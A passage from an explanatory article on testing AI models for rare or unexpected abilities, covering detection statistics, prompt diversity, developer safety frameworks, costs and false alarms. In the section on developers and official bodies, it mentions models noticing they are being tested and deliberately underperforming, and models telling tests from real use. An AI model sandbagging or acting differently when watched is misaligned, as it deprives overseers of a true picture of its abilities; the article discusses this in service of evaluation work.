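| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.3% |

Conversely, the last column shows how common the ability could still be when every attempt has failed. This upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance, or about 3/*n*. After 100 failures in a row, a tester can rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. A tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching an ability that appears in 1% of attempts.

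Such small rates matter after release. According to Jones and colleagues, released models receive billions of requests a day. If a billion of those requests could bring out a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, users would see it about a thousand times a day, but a test with 1,000 attempts would miss it 99.9% of the time.

These figures cover only the prompts that the testers tried, which in practice is probably a more serious limit than the number of attempts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is suitable for revealing an ability, and the ability appears in half of all attempts with a suitable prompt and never with any other. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 1,000 times will miss the ability 99.9% of the time, while a tester who runs 1,000 different prompts once each will miss it 61% of the time. Either tester, after seeing no successes, would report an upper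 bound of 0.3%, but the first tester's bound applies only to a single prompt.

More attempts with the same prompt would probably not have produced the attack on AES either.

### What developers and official bodies do about it

Developers' safety frameworks already reflect some of this. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on elicitation, independent outside testing, monitoring after launch, and whether the model notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release for the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

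Wider elicitation means trying more kinds of prompts, tools, agent teams and further training, as well as making more attempts. It also makes sense to test models with reasoning on and off, since tests without reasoning show what a model can do without leaving a written record. Developers need to repeat the tests after release, because users find new prompts and build new software around a model even when its parameters haven't changed.

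Frameworks still depend heavily on lists. Google DeepMind assesses named risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 also has a threshold for the overall pace of progress. A model meets it if capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. This threshold may detect a general acceleration that a list of abilities would miss, but it can't identify a single new ability, for the same reason that a capability index can't.

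### Costs, and surprises that are not dangers

Thorough elicitation is expensive. Finding the weakness in HAWK cost roughly $100,000, so 299 attempts on that scale would cost about $30 million for one task and one model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR measures are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, and Cotra doubts that METR can create enough long software tasks to keep up. More testing also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and each has a 1% chance of wrongly indicating a dangerous ability, the developer will have about ten false alarms to investigate before releasing each new model.

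How surprising an ability is depends on how wrong people's expectations were, and has no fixed relation to harm. Developers who responded to every surprise by delaying the model or removing the ability would be confusing the two. Instructions for making dangerous chemicals are harmful even though everyone expects a model trained on chemistry texts to know some of them. Reciting a CRC-32 table may surprise people, but anyone can copy the table from public code. Some surprises make people safer. Mythos found HAWK's weakness during the NIST competition, so cryptographers learned of it before anyone relied on the scheme.

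There is still reason to treat unexpected abilities with more care than expected ones of the same kind, because nobody has prepared for them. Developers have safeguards against requests for help making chemical weapons because they anticipated the problem. Author recognition is not among the main risks in Google DeepMind's report, and it would do little damage to most people. It could be serious for an anonymous whistleblower who has also published under their own name, and they would have had no reason to disguise their style before April 2026.
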